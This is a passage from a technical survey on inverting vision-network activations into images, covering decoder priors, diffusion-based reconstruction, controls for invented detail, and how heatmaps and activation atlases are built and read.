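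They scored each reconstruction by running it and the original through a third network and taking the cosine similarity of the two output vectors, instead of measuring pixel error. They did this with two scoring networks, CLIP and a larger SigLIP2 model. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher with both, at all four resolutions from 224 to 512 pixels.

Two significance tests supported the difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences between paired scores consistently go in one direction, and the bootstrap repeats the comparison on random resamples of the images. All the p-values were below 0.01, and the weakest result was at 384 pixels with the SigLIP2 scorer, where the bootstrap gave 0.00022. Some of the other p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Counting over 100,000 resamples can't establish a value that small, so these are best read as meaning that no resample went the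 other way.

These tests rule out a lucky choice of images, but they don't show how large the difference is or how much retraining the decoders would change it. A SigLIP2 scorer might give higher scores to reconstructions from its own model family, but CLIP gave the same ranking. Both scorers were trained on images and captions, so their scores probably depend more on recognisable content than on exact shades or textures. The evidence is therefore good that SigLIP2 keeps more recognisable content, but weaker that it keeps more image detail in general.

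Allakhverdov and colleagues also decoded a range of other encoders. Encoders trained on image-based tasks generally scored higher, as did those with larger inputs, such as the segmentation model SAM at 1,024 pixels. These encoders differ in several ways at once, so their ranking is weaker evidence about the effect of training goals than the comparison between the two SigLIP models.

### Colour changes as rotations of the activations

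A decoder can also show what a change to the activations would look like. Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue values in 1,024 photographs and recorded SigLIP2's activations before and after. They then looked for a single matrix Q that would turn each original vector into the matching vector from the swapped photograph, at every position in the grid.

They required Q to be orthogonal, so it preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, as a rotation does. They also required it to be its own inverse, since swapping red and blue twice restores the original photograph. Suppose that a layer of two neurons outputs r + b and r − b, where r and b are the amounts of red and blue. Swapping the colors in a patch with r = 3 and b = 1 changes the output from (4, 2) to (4, −2), so Q leaves the first coordinate unchanged and flips the sign of the second.

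On new photographs, applying Q to the activations and then decoding gave almost the same picture as swapping the colours first and then encoding and decoding. When Allakhverdov and colleagues dropped both requirements and fitted any linear map, its eigenvalues still lay close to 1 or −1. In other words, the best map kept some directions nearly unchanged and reversed others, so this structure came from the encoder and not only from the restrictions on Q. (They call these maps rotations, but a map that reverses an odd number of directions is strictly a reflection.)

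The decoder could not have learned the swap, because its training pairs contained no swapped photographs. Q came only from the encoder's activations on images outside the decoder's training set. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* describes the same kind of decoder and colour edits. It also reports tests with vision-language models, which confirmed that the swaps change the colours of objects in the reconstructions.

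Dimming the blue in a photograph by 10% also corresponded to a linear map, but this map isn't a rotation because it shrinks some directions. Applying it twelve times should leave about 28% of the blue, and the decoded pictures did lose their blue progressively. A third map turned the activations of greyscale photographs into those of colour ones, and worked for skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours are predictable. The map can supply typical colours learned from the training pairs so, as with HOG, its success doesn't mean the greyscale activations contained the colours.

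### Does reconstruction quality rank encoders fairly?

The derivation above describes the best possible decoder. A real one has limited size and training data, so some of its blur may come from failing to extract information that the activations contain. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures this by comparing a linear decoder with decoders up to 16 times as wide. For layers that compress their input, wider decoders kept recovering more, so any one decoder gives only a lower bound on what the layer contains. Very large decoders can instead overstate what the layer contains, because they can memorise their training set. The paper checks for this by training the same decoders on shuffled pairs, in which the activations belong to the wrong inputs.

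Differences between encoders were more stable than the scores themselves. The paper compares trained networks with randomly initialised ones by R², the share of the variation in unseen inputs that a decoder recovers. The sign of the difference was the same with the linear decoder and the widest one in 18 of 20 cases. The size of the difference typically changed by 0.01, and by at most 0.061. The paper therefore treats differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

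Using the same decoder for every encoder makes the comparison fairer, because a larger decoder can't explain why one encoder does better. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) makes this argument in a related setting, where the same small network, with about 15.9 million parameters, reads each video encoder's activations. But two encoders can hold the same information in different formats, and one format may suit the shared decoder better. The comparison therefore ranks encoders by how much that decoder can extract, and a different decoder design could change the order.

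When two encoders score closely, the decoder's size can matter more than the choice of encoder. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trained decoders on several frozen encoders and scored them by rFID, which compares the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of the originals. Lower is better. With the same large decoder, DINOv2 scored 0.49 and SigLIP2 0.53. Shrinking DINOv2's decoder raised its score to 0.58, a bigger change than the gap between the two encoders. The masked autoencoder MAE scored 0.16, and its lead is much larger than the effect of shrinking the decoder. MAE learned by filling in missing parts of images, so its lead fits the finding that image-based training preserves more of the picture.

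A larger decoder can help only if the activations contain the missing detail. *DINO-Tok* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined images reconstructed from the last layer of a frozen DINO encoder. The images had shifted colours, missing textures and a low peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy. Adding activations from an earlier layer restored the colours and textures, which suggests that the last layer, rather than the decoder, was the main limit.

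Zheng and colleagues conclude that frozen encoders keep enough low-level detail for good reconstructions, while Jia and colleagues conclude that DINO's last layer lacks it. Much of the disagreement comes from how reconstructions are scored. Peak signal-to-noise ratio compares each pixel with the original, whereas rFID compares two collections of images, so a decoder can do well on rFID by adding realistic texture that wasn't in the photograph. Zheng and colleagues' adversarial loss encourages this by penalising pictures that a second network can tell apart from real photographs. That network can easily spot the blurred average of many preimages, so the decoder learns to output something sharper. The sharpness of its pictures then no longer measures how much of the input the layer's activations leave undetermined.

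## How much do generative models recover, and how much do they invent?

A decoder trained on squared error produces blurry pictures because it outputs the average of the images that fit the activations. A generative model instead outputs one of those images, chosen at random. A pixel that is black in half of the matching images and white in the other half comes out black or white instead of mid-grey. The picture is therefore sharp, but it could be any of the matching images, including the original.

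Sampling costs pixel accuracy. On this pixel, a random choice has an average squared error of 0.5, twice that of mid-grey. The same doubling holds for whole images. If x is the original, m is the average of the matching images and x′ is an independent sample from them, then

E‖x − x′‖² = 2 E‖x − m‖².

Even a perfect sampler therefore has twice the squared error of the blurred average.

### Conditioning a diffusion model on activations

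Many recent methods take their image prior from a diffusion model, which is trained to predict the random noise added to images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Models such as Stable Diffusion normally take a text prompt and produce an image that fits it.

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead uses a classifier's activations to control the picture. It keeps a small version of Stable Diffusion frozen and attaches a ControlNet, which consists of trainable copies of some of Stable Diffusion's blocks. The copies receive the activations and add their outputs to those of the frozen blocks. The connecting layers start with weights of zero, so the combined model at first behaves exactly like the original and then gradually learns to use the activations. The text prompt is the same for every image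 and specifies only a detailed, high-quality picture.

The activations come from the last layer that still has a grid of positions. In ResNet50, this grid is 7 by 7, with 2,048 numbers at each position. The method enlarges the grid to 32 by 32 to fit the diffusion model's grid, and a small convolutional network reduces the 2,048 numbers to 320. Training for each classifier took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs.

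Training rewards only the prediction of noise and never compares activations. Neukirch and colleagues therefore checked the match afterwards by running the finished pictures back through the classifier. They made 10,000 reconstructions, ten for each ImageNet class, from ResNet50 and two newer classifiers, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2:

| Classifier | Median cosine with the original activations | Original's top label among the top five | Same top label |
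|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 87% | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% | 76% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% | 81% |

The pictures from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely match the photographs in layout, colour and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 mostly show the right kind of object in the right place, but with less accurate colours and textures. A ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure reached a cosine of 0.50, which suggests that some of the gap comes from training rather than the design.

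Averaging the activations over the grid first made the results much worse. The cosine fell to between 0.09 and 0.18, and top-five agreement to between 42% and 47%. Averaging removes information about where things are, so a poor match at individual positions is expected. That doesn't explain the drop in label agreement, because these classifiers compute their labels from that same average. The averaged vector must contain the information needed to determine the label, so the diffusion model evidently used it poorly.

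### Pictures of weakened concepts

Neukirch and colleagues also used the generator to show what a concept in the activations looks like. They split the activation vector at each position into a sum of parts, one for each concept plus a remainder. They multiplied one concept's part by 0.25, generated pictures from the original and the changed activations, and measured how much each pixel differed. Both pictures started from the same random noise, because otherwise they would differ even if the activations were unchanged. They repeated this with five different noise samples and took the median difference at each pixel.

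One test used ConvNeXt's activations for photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Weakening one of three concepts mainly changed the sky and background, weakening another changed the bird's head and breast, and weakening the third changed the branches and leaves.

Strengthening a concept worked less well. Neukirch and colleagues suspect this is because it produces larger activations than any the generator was trained on. Blending can cause a similar problem. When they mixed the activations of two photographs, the reconstruction usually matched its target worst at equal proportions, perhaps because no natural image produces such a mixture. The generator can still output a realistic picture from activations that don't correspond to any real image.

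### Starting from the average image

FeatInv starts from noise unrelated to the activations, while Perera and colleagues start from an estimate of the image's latent, the compressed grid of numbers that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into a picture. One network predicts the average latent of the images that fit the activations. Another predicts the covariance of those latents, which describes how far they spread around the average and which values vary together.

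The earlier five-pixel row, whose average is a smooth ramp from black to white, shows why it matters which values vary together. If each pixel varied separately around that average, the second could be white and the fourth black, which is impossible wherever the edge is.

A full covariance would have far too many entries to predict. Perera and colleagues write it as AAᵀ and let the matrix A link each position only to neighbours within a 5 by 5 window. The starting point is then

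z₀ = μ + Aε,

where μ is the predicted average and ε is random noise.

A method called flow matching carries this starting point to an image. In training, a straight line joins z₀ to the latent z₁ of the actual photograph:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁.

A network learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from the current point z_t, the time t and the activations. To make a picture, the method follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1.

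The network learns by squared error, so each prediction is an average. The picture can still be sharp because the method takes several steps. The black-or-white pixel has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the random start is 0.9. The start contains no information about the pixel's colour, so the predicted direction leads to 0.5, and a single full step ends at grey. A half step leads to 0.7. Halfway along, a value of 0.7 has an 83% chance of being on its way to white, so the second half step ends at 0.83. More steps bring the value closer to 1, and a start below 0.5 ends near 0 in the same way.

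The covariance also provides an uncertainty map, which gives the standard deviation of each latent value at each grid position. The map estimates where the activations don't fully determine the image, and the flow network receives it as an extra input. However, the covariance network learns from the errors of the network that predicts the average, so a high value can mean either that the layer lost the detail or that the average-predicting network failed to extract it.

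### Pixel accuracy and perceptual quality

Perera and colleagues tested their method on ConvNeXt, Swin, DINOv3 and two networks trained on images with text (SigLIP 2 and PE-Spatial). For comparison, they retrained earlier inversion methods in the same setting. They measured pixel accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. They also used LPIPS, which compares the activations two pictures produce in a separate network and is meant to reflect how similar people find the pictures. Lower LPIPS is better. The last column below gives the feature error after re-encoding, as cosine distance.

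| Network | PSNR | Best PSNR of another method | LPIPS | Best LPIPS of another method | Feature error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.78 | 21.86 | 0.171 | 0.186 | 0.052 |
| Swin | 21.27 | 22.53 | 0.159 | 0.168 | 0.591 |
| DINOv3 | 20.57 | 21.35 | 0.193 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| SigLIP 2 | 20.20 | 21.01 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.282 |
| PE-Spatial | 21.81 | 22.78 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.113 |

Their method had the best LPIPS on every network, but a one-step method always had the best PSNR. Perera and colleagues expected this, because lowering pixel error generally worsens perceptual quality. The number of steps creates the same trade-off within their method. On ConvNeXt, a single step, which should return roughly the average image, gave a PSNR of 21.87 and an FID of 50.75 (FID is the same kind of statistical comparison as rFID, and lower is better). With 20 evaluations of the network, PSNR fell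 to 20.78 and FID improved to 4.19. Doubling the squared error would lower PSNR by about 3 decibels, so the drop of about 1 decibel is modest, though neither model is a perfect averager or a perfect sampler.

Most of the benefit of the new starting point comes from the predicted average. On ConvNeXt, LPIPS was 0.197 when the flow started from unrelated noise and 0.175 when it started from the average plus noise of one fixed strength. Using the full covariance lowered it slightly further, to 0.171. Predicting a separate noise strength for each value, without links between neighbours, gave 0.176, so the small gain from the covariance comes from those links.

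The retrained FeatInv had the highest score on all five networks for MUSIQ, which rates a picture's quality without comparing it to the original. But its pictures were evidently poor copies of the originals, with the lowest PSNR on all five networks, between 14.5 and 16.2, and an LPIPS roughly double that of Perera and colleagues.

Swin is unusual because its reconstructions are among the closest to the originals, yet their activations are far from the target. Every other method in the comparison also had a feature error above 0.56 on Swin. Swin's activations may depend on fine detail that has little effect on how the picture looks.

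### How much of the detail comes from the prior?

The main objection to these methods is that a strong prior can supply detail that the activations don't contain. Text decoders face a similar objection, since a language model can infer a plausible answer. The effect shows when the activations lose information. Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's activations heavily with JPEG and retrained every method on the result. Their own method's PSNR fell from 20.78 to 16.78 and its LPIPS doubled to 0.353, so its reconstructions were much less like the originals. They remained fairly realistic, though. The FID rose to 10.28, which is still far better than the 63.58 that FIA-Align, an earlier one-step method, scored on intact activations.

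Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio, the probability of a convincing picture if the method has recovered the target divided by the probability of one if it hasn't. In their illustration, a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%. The ratio is 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence of recovery. They then suppose that a genuine reconstruction can pick out the true image from 100 candidates 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, which gives a ratio of 90.

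FeatInv's label agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Neukirch and colleagues generated pictures from class names alone, with prompts such as "an image of a tench, which is a kind of cyprinid". The classifiers put the named class in their top five for 89% to 93% of these pictures. Reconstructions from ResNet50's features reached 87%, so a generator given only the class could have done as well. Reconstructions from ConvNeXt's and SwinV2's features scored slightly above their class-name baselines, at 94% and 95%.

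They also had each classifier label the pictures made from the other two classifiers' activations. Top-five agreement was between 85% and 95%:

| Activations from | Labelled by ResNet50 | Labelled by ConvNeXt | Labelled by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 87% | 85% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| SwinV2 | 94% | 95% | 95% |

This rules out pictures that satisfy only one network, which pixel optimisation without a prior can produce. It doesn't answer the objection, because all three networks would also correctly label a typical picture of the right class. The close match in layout and colour for ConvNeXt and SwinV2 is better evidence of recovery, because a class name doesn't determine either of them.

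Changing the prior while keeping the target fixed is a more direct test. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, did this with feature vectors from several image models, some computed from photographs and others predicted from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They inverted each vector with no prior, with the untrained generator of the deep image prior, and with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Stronger priors made the pictures more plausible but could change the identity, pose or layout of what they showed. Other content stayed the same. A striped dalmatian, for example, kept its stripes under stronger priors, so the stripes probably came from the predicted vector rather than the generator. The comparison covered only four images, which Li and colleagues chose from eight partly for the visual quality of their inversions, so it can't show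 how often a prior changes the content.

A prior can also help to recover the original. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, inverted successive layers of the classifier VGG19. Plain pixel optimisation gave reasonable copies of the input up to about the 11th of its 19 layers. The deep image prior extended this to the 13th layer, and a generator trained on natural images to the 15th. The priors brought the results closer to the input, so they did more than invent detail. A prior rules out most of the unnatural images that would produce the same activations, which leaves fewer candidates for the input. The comparison covers three images judged by eye.

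### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

That paper is mainly about reconstructing what a person saw from brain scans. These methods use similar generators but also need a regression model to predict the image's features from the scan. Shirakawa and colleagues examined two methods that had produced realistic pictures. They shuffled the readings of each voxel, a small volume of the brain, across the test images, so that the scans no longer corresponded to the images. For each image, they generated five pictures and kept the one closest to the original, as one of the published studies had done. Some of the results were still convincing.

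The dataset helps to explain this. Its images fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the same groups appeared in the training and test sets. A linear regression can only predict a weighted sum of the feature vectors it saw in training:

ŷ = Σ mᵢyᵢ.

If those vectors form a few tight clusters, every prediction lies in the small space they span, whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". With so few possible outputs, five attempts can be enough to produce something close to the original.

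Reconstructions may also score well without much of the scan. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed about 14,000 voxel readings to 50 numbers before reconstruction. One of the methods they tested kept 75% to 100% of its original performance, depending on the measure. They concluded that much of what the pictures show comes from the generators' priors.

These results don't transfer directly to neural networks. Brain scans are noisy, whereas FeatInv receives about 100,000 exact numbers from ResNet50 for each image and doesn't have to predict them. But Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generators without scans, giving them the true features of each image. The pictures then had the right meaning but did not closely resemble the originals. The problem therefore lies in the features, the generator or both, and it can also affect the inversion of a network.

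### Checks for invented detail

The simplest check is to draw several samples from the same activations. If a bird's perch is a branch in one picture and a wire in the next, the activations and the generator together don't determine the perch. But samples can also agree on a detail that the activations don't determine. If a pixel is white in nine out of ten images that match the activations, it will be white in all of five samples 59% of the time. The check also fails if researchers show only the best sample. One of the two brain-scan methods was later changed to generate five pictures and show three chosen at random.

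Re-encoding means running the reconstruction back through the network, as Neukirch and colleagues and Perera and colleagues did. A large feature error shows that the picture isn't a preimage. But the error can be small even when some details are invented, because the layer may be invariant to them. For example, the toy unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) outputs 3 for both the true input (1, 2) and the wrong input (10, −7).

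Shuffling the activations between images measures how well the prior does with the wrong information. In their EEG reconstructions, Li and colleagues gave the generator predictions for a different image and scored the result against the original target. With the right predictions, comparing CLIP features identified the original over a random alternative 83% of the time. With shuffled predictions, this fell to 49%, about chance. A common measure of structural similarity fell only from 0.454 to 0.400, so most of that score did not depend on having the right information. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that such a control has to include the whole procedure, so if researchers normally pick the best of five pictures, they should do the same with the shuffled data.

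A method can get a good identification score by recovering only an image's category. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, describes how a generator produces its typical picture of a class as the signal fades. Suppose a test set is half giraffes and half aeroplanes, and the method always gets the category right but can't distinguish images within a category. When choosing between the true image and a random alternative, it is right every time the alternative is from the other category and half the time otherwise, so it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 75%.

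Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend choosing alternatives from the same category and testing on categories that were absent from training. When Shirakawa and colleagues left whole groups of images out of training, the regression's accuracy at identifying the correct group fell sharply, often to 0%. The main FeatInv results use the same 1,000 classes for training and testing. Neukirch and colleagues also tried FeatInv on artworks, which differ in style from its training photographs. The reconstructions mostly kept the content, but their style differed more from the original than it did for photographs. Leaving giraffes, for example, out of the ControlNet's training would not remove them from the diffusion model, which may already have learned what they look like. It is harder to tell one giraffe from another using only the diffusion model's prior.

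## How are recovered features shown as heatmaps?

A heatmap reduces each position in an image or text to one number and shows that number as a colour. The meaning of a bright patch depends on what the number measures, which can be how strongly a channel responded, how much signal an inversion recovered, how large the inversion's error was, or how uncertain the decoder was.

### What a coloured cell means

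The simplest heatmap shows how strongly one channel activates at each position. In a layer with a 14 by 14 grid, one channel has 196 activations. High values show where the channel responded but not what it responded to, so a channel that detects both cats and cars gives a bright patch for either.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a way to combine all the channels into one map for a chosen class. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the method takes the derivatives of the class score with respect to each channel and averages them over all positions to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero. This is a form of attribution, but the map is as coarse as the layer's grid.

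After an inversion, a heatmap can show the size of the recovered signal at each pixel or token. For example, if a pixel's recovered colour values are (2, −1, 2), the signal there has size 3, the length of that vector. A high value shows where the method put the signal, but it doesn't indicate whether the signal is accurate.

A heatmap of reconstruction error shows how accurately features were recovered in each part of an image. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) made such maps for models that answer questions about images. An image encoder outputs a vector for each patch of the image, and a small network called a connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. Li and colleagues trained another network to recover the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, then measured the squared error at each patch. When asked "What is the fifth number?"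 about one photograph, the model LLaVA wrongly answered 18. Patches showing the fifth number, an 8, were among the ten with the highest error.

They also tested photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, with the area containing the answer marked. For LLaVA and another model, Idefics2, higher error in that area was associated with more wrong answers. A third model, Qwen2.5-VL, showed no clear relationship.

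Li and colleagues acknowledge that the error may come from the recovery network rather than the connector. When they replaced LLaVA's simple recovery network with a transformer, the average error on these photographs rose from 0.050 to 0.237. They used much larger transformers for the other two models, so the error maps of different models aren't directly comparable. Qwen2.5-VL's average error on a set of ordinary photographs was 1.07. Li and colleagues had scaled the vectors to a standard deviation of 1, so if that error is an average per number, a network would do about as well by always predicting the mean. Qwen2.5-VL's maps may therefore show little about the connector.

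An uncertainty map, such as the one Perera and colleagues predict, can be low where the error is high. If a pixel is white in nine out of ten images that match the activations, the best prediction is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, but the squared error is 0.81 when the pixel is black. Low uncertainty also doesn't show that the layer used a pixel. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (2019) points out that images are redundant, so a decoder may recover a pixel that wasn't used to compute the activations. For example, it could fill in a patch of clear sky from the sky around it.

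### Stretching a coarse grid over the image

Most methods use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, to stretch a 14 by 14 grid over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth heatmap looks more precise than it is. *F-CAM* (2021) notes that some networks shrink the image by a factor of up to 32, and that interpolation ignores the colour and texture of objects, so the edges of a bright region may not follow the edges of anything in the photograph.

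The location can also be wrong, because a cell's activation depends on its receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it. In deep layers this area is usually much larger than the 16 by 16 pixels under the cell.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested this with a classifier that could not use the bottom 24% of the image. They permanently set to zero all the weights that read the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last convolutional grid. The top five rows have large receptive fields, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels had no effect on the output. The classifier was still correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

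They then made images with two animals of the same class, one of them mostly in the unused strip. Grad-CAM coloured the strip anyway, and the values there, measured by vector length, were about 22% of the whole map. Six of the other seven methods tested also coloured the strip.

Grad-CAM can highlight locations that later layers ignore because it uses one weight for a channel's whole grid. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 at the top and 2 at the bottom, and later layers give the top a weight of 1 and the bottom a weight of 0. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.5, so its map shows 1 in both places. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, which here equals the weight at that location, so its map shows 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom.

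HiResCAM therefore left the unused strip blank, but its stretched map was blank over the bottom 136 rows of pixels (61% of the image), including 82 rows that the classifier could use. So a blank area in a stretched heatmap is weak evidence that the network ignored that part of the photograph.

Several methods replace the interpolation. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) computes each pixel as a weighted combination of the whole grid, with weights that follow a bell curve. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) spreads each cell's value over its entire receptive field and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. This shows everywhere the information could have come from, which may be too large an area, since Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from a central block of activations showed that the area that matters can be clearly smaller.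 *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the activations to 224 by 224 before computing the heatmap. The map is sharper and scores better on tests that hide parts of the image, but some of the fine detail has to come from the trained upsampler.

### Source-grounded feature inversion

Shu designed source-grounded feature inversion to show what a chosen feature corresponds to in a particular input. He objects to pixel optimisation because more than one image can match the target, so the result depends on the starting image and the penalties. Pixel optimisation also uses the network's derivatives at its own candidate images rather than at the photograph that produced the feature.

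Shu's method runs the original photograph through the network and keeps the derivatives at that point. It then works backwards in stages, estimating the activations at each earlier stage until it reaches the pixels. Each stage starts from a signal that back-propagation provides:

R = Jᵀh / C

Here h is the later stage's activations, C is its number of channels, and J is the table of derivatives that describes how small changes at the earlier stage affect the later one.

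This signal follows the right connections, but it is too large where the layer amplifies its input and too small where the layer weakens it. Suppose a layer with one channel doubles its input, so 3 becomes 6. The derivative is 2, so back-propagating the 6 gives 2 × 6 = 12 instead of 3. If the layer halves its input, 3 becomes 1.5 and back-propagation gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

The first correction, G, rescales the signal. For the doubling layer, G is 1/4. A real layer has many channels that affect each other, so G is a matrix, and Shu fits it by regression on 4,096 images for which the true activations are known:

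G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹

S_HR is the average product of the true activations and the backward signals, S_RR is the average product of the backward signals with themselves, and λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. For images, each spatial frequency has its own matrix, so coarse and fine patterns get different corrections.

G is the same for every image, whereas the derivatives can change from image to image, especially in networks with attention. The second correction, D, uses the current image's derivatives to check the first estimate, y₀ = GR:

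y = y₀ + D Jᵀ(h − Jy₀)

Suppose the layer usually doubles its input but triples it for one image, so 3 becomes 9. Back-propagating 9 gives 27, and multiplying by G = 1/4 gives an estimate of 6.75. Tripling this estimate gives 20.25 instead of 9, a mismatch of −11.25, which back-propagation turns into −33.75. Multiplying by D = 1/9 gives a correction of −3.75, which brings the estimate to 3. For images that the layer doubles, the mismatch is zero and D changes nothing. Real derivatives vary in many more ways, so a single fitted D removes only part of the error.

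Each new query then takes one reverse pass, which starts from the chosen activations, applies both corrections at each stage, and passes the corrected estimate back to the previous stage. This took about 0.14 seconds on ResNet18. The same matrices work for different images, layers and channels, but each network needs its own set, which took up 0.8 to 25 gibibytes.

Both corrections made the recovered signal more similar to the original photograph. On ResNet18, the pixel cosine between the two was 0.0002 without correction, 0.901 with G alone and 0.938 with both corrections. On the vision transformer ViT-B/32, D raised the cosine from 0.312 to 0.702.

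### How much does the chosen feature determine?

A target of all zeros gave a picture of all zeros, as expected from the design, because neither correction adds a constant. This result rules out a fixed image stored in the matrices, but it doesn't show how much the target contributes otherwise. Swapping the source photograph shifted the ResNet18 result to the new source.

Shu also kept the source and replaced only the target activations with those of another image:

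| Network | Cosine with source, original target | Cosine with source, replaced target | Cosine with the replaced target's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.023 |
| Swin-T | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.031 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.692 | 0.100 | 0.249 |

On ResNet18, the new target made almost no difference, probably because the derivatives depend on which units were active at every stage, and this pattern already contains much of the information in the photograph. The target had far more influence on ViT-B/32. The result also depends on which single channel is chosen. Pictures from three different channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.497 with each other on ResNet18 and 0.099 on Swin-T.

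Because the method needs the original input, it relates a feature to a known photograph and doesn't show what the activations alone reveal.

Shu made heatmaps of this relationship for ViT-B/32, which divides a photograph into 49 patches. For each patch, he kept only that patch's activation vector and inverted it. He did this with 128 photographs at three depths. At layer 2, 42% of the recovered signal was in the patch itself. This fell to 14% at layer 8 and 6.5% at layer 14. An even spread across the patches would give 2%.

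Attention mixes information between patches, so some spreading is expected, but the corrections can also spread the signal. In the language model GPT-2, a token's activations can't depend on later tokens. Yet when Shu inverted activations from every position in 24 short texts, later tokens received an average of 43% of the signal with the corrections and none without them. Some of the spread in the ViT-B/32 maps may therefore come from the method.

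These maps also don't show what the network uses to choose a label. Setting any patch's vector to zero at layer 14 had no effect on the label, because the classifier uses only a separate summary token at that point, yet inverting the patch vectors still produced pictures.

Shu tested which features affect a decision by replacing the top-ranked channels with their average values. He ranked channels by multiplying each activation by the derivative of the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. The test covered three networks, four depths in each, and groups of 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels. In all 48 settings, removing the top-ranked group reduced the lead more than removing matched random groups did. However, the test used only 16 photographs per network, and the ranking already estimates the effect of removal. The result supports the choice of channels but doesn't show that their pictures are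 accurate.

For GPT-2 small, the heatmap shows how much of the recovered signal falls on each token. Shu used 72 texts of 16 tokens, each ending in an ambiguous word such as "bank", and inverted the output of the layer 6 attention module at that word. The words that indicated the ambiguous word's meaning received 35% of the signal, compared with 16% for random sets of words in similar positions, a difference of 19.0 percentage points (95% interval 9.6 to 29.7).

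Shu chose layer 6 because it had the largest difference of the six layers he tried, and the interval doesn't account for that choice. The uncorrected signal also gave a difference of 0.178, so the corrections had no clear effect on this measure. They did reduce the share on the ambiguous word itself, from 51% to 17%.

### The activation atlas

Each of these heatmaps covers a single input. In 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* introduced a way to survey a whole layer of InceptionV1. The method took one activation vector from a random position in each of a million photographs and used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. It then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and inverted each average into a small picture.

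In a middle layer, one region of the atlas contained animal heads, another contained text, and a path across a third led from water to beaches to rocky cliffs. One picture linked to great white sharks resembled the red stitching on a baseball, which suggested that a baseball could mislead the classifier. Pasting one onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 photographs, produced the intended label about 40% of the time. The researchers picked promising examples, and some pairs of classes gave no patch that worked.

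Averaging can create a feature that no photograph produced. If half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), and its picture may show a blend of the two. A rare feature can also disappear among more common ones, so cell size affects what the atlas shows.

The flat layout distorts distances. At most three points on a flat map can be equally far from one another, so four concepts that all differ equally can't be shown that way. A smooth path on the map may therefore not be smooth in the original activations. Changing UMAP's settings can also change the map, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. For the same reason, it is hard to learn much by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

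### Reading the colours

Many heatmaps have a separate colour scale for each image. *Grad-CAM*, for example, normalises its maps for display. If one map peaks at 10 and another at 0.1, dividing each by its own maximum makes both peaks equally bright. Colours can be compared within a map but not between maps. In Shu's display of all 49 patch queries, each picture is scaled to its own 99th percentile, so an inverse with small values can look as strong as one with large values. Within each picture, all values above that percentile look the same.

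A percentile threshold marks part of every heatmap. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes networks that compare the vector at each position with a stored example of an object part, such as a beak. The usual display enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around values above the 90th percentile. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 5,000 pixels are above that threshold even if there is no beak.

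Shares that add up to 1, like those in the GPT-2 heatmaps, don't show the total signal. Signals of (1, 1, 2) and (100, 100, 200) both become 25%, 25% and 50%. A token's share can also fall when its own signal stays the same but another token's signal grows.

Readers of a heatmap with both positive and negative values need to know what zero means. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so evidence against a class looks the same as no evidence. Li and colleagues' example map is blue where the original vector is longer than the recovered one and red where it is shorter. A neutral colour means only that the lengths match, so the recovery can still be inaccurate. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the same length, but their squared distance is 50. Yellow squares mark the patches with the highest actual error.

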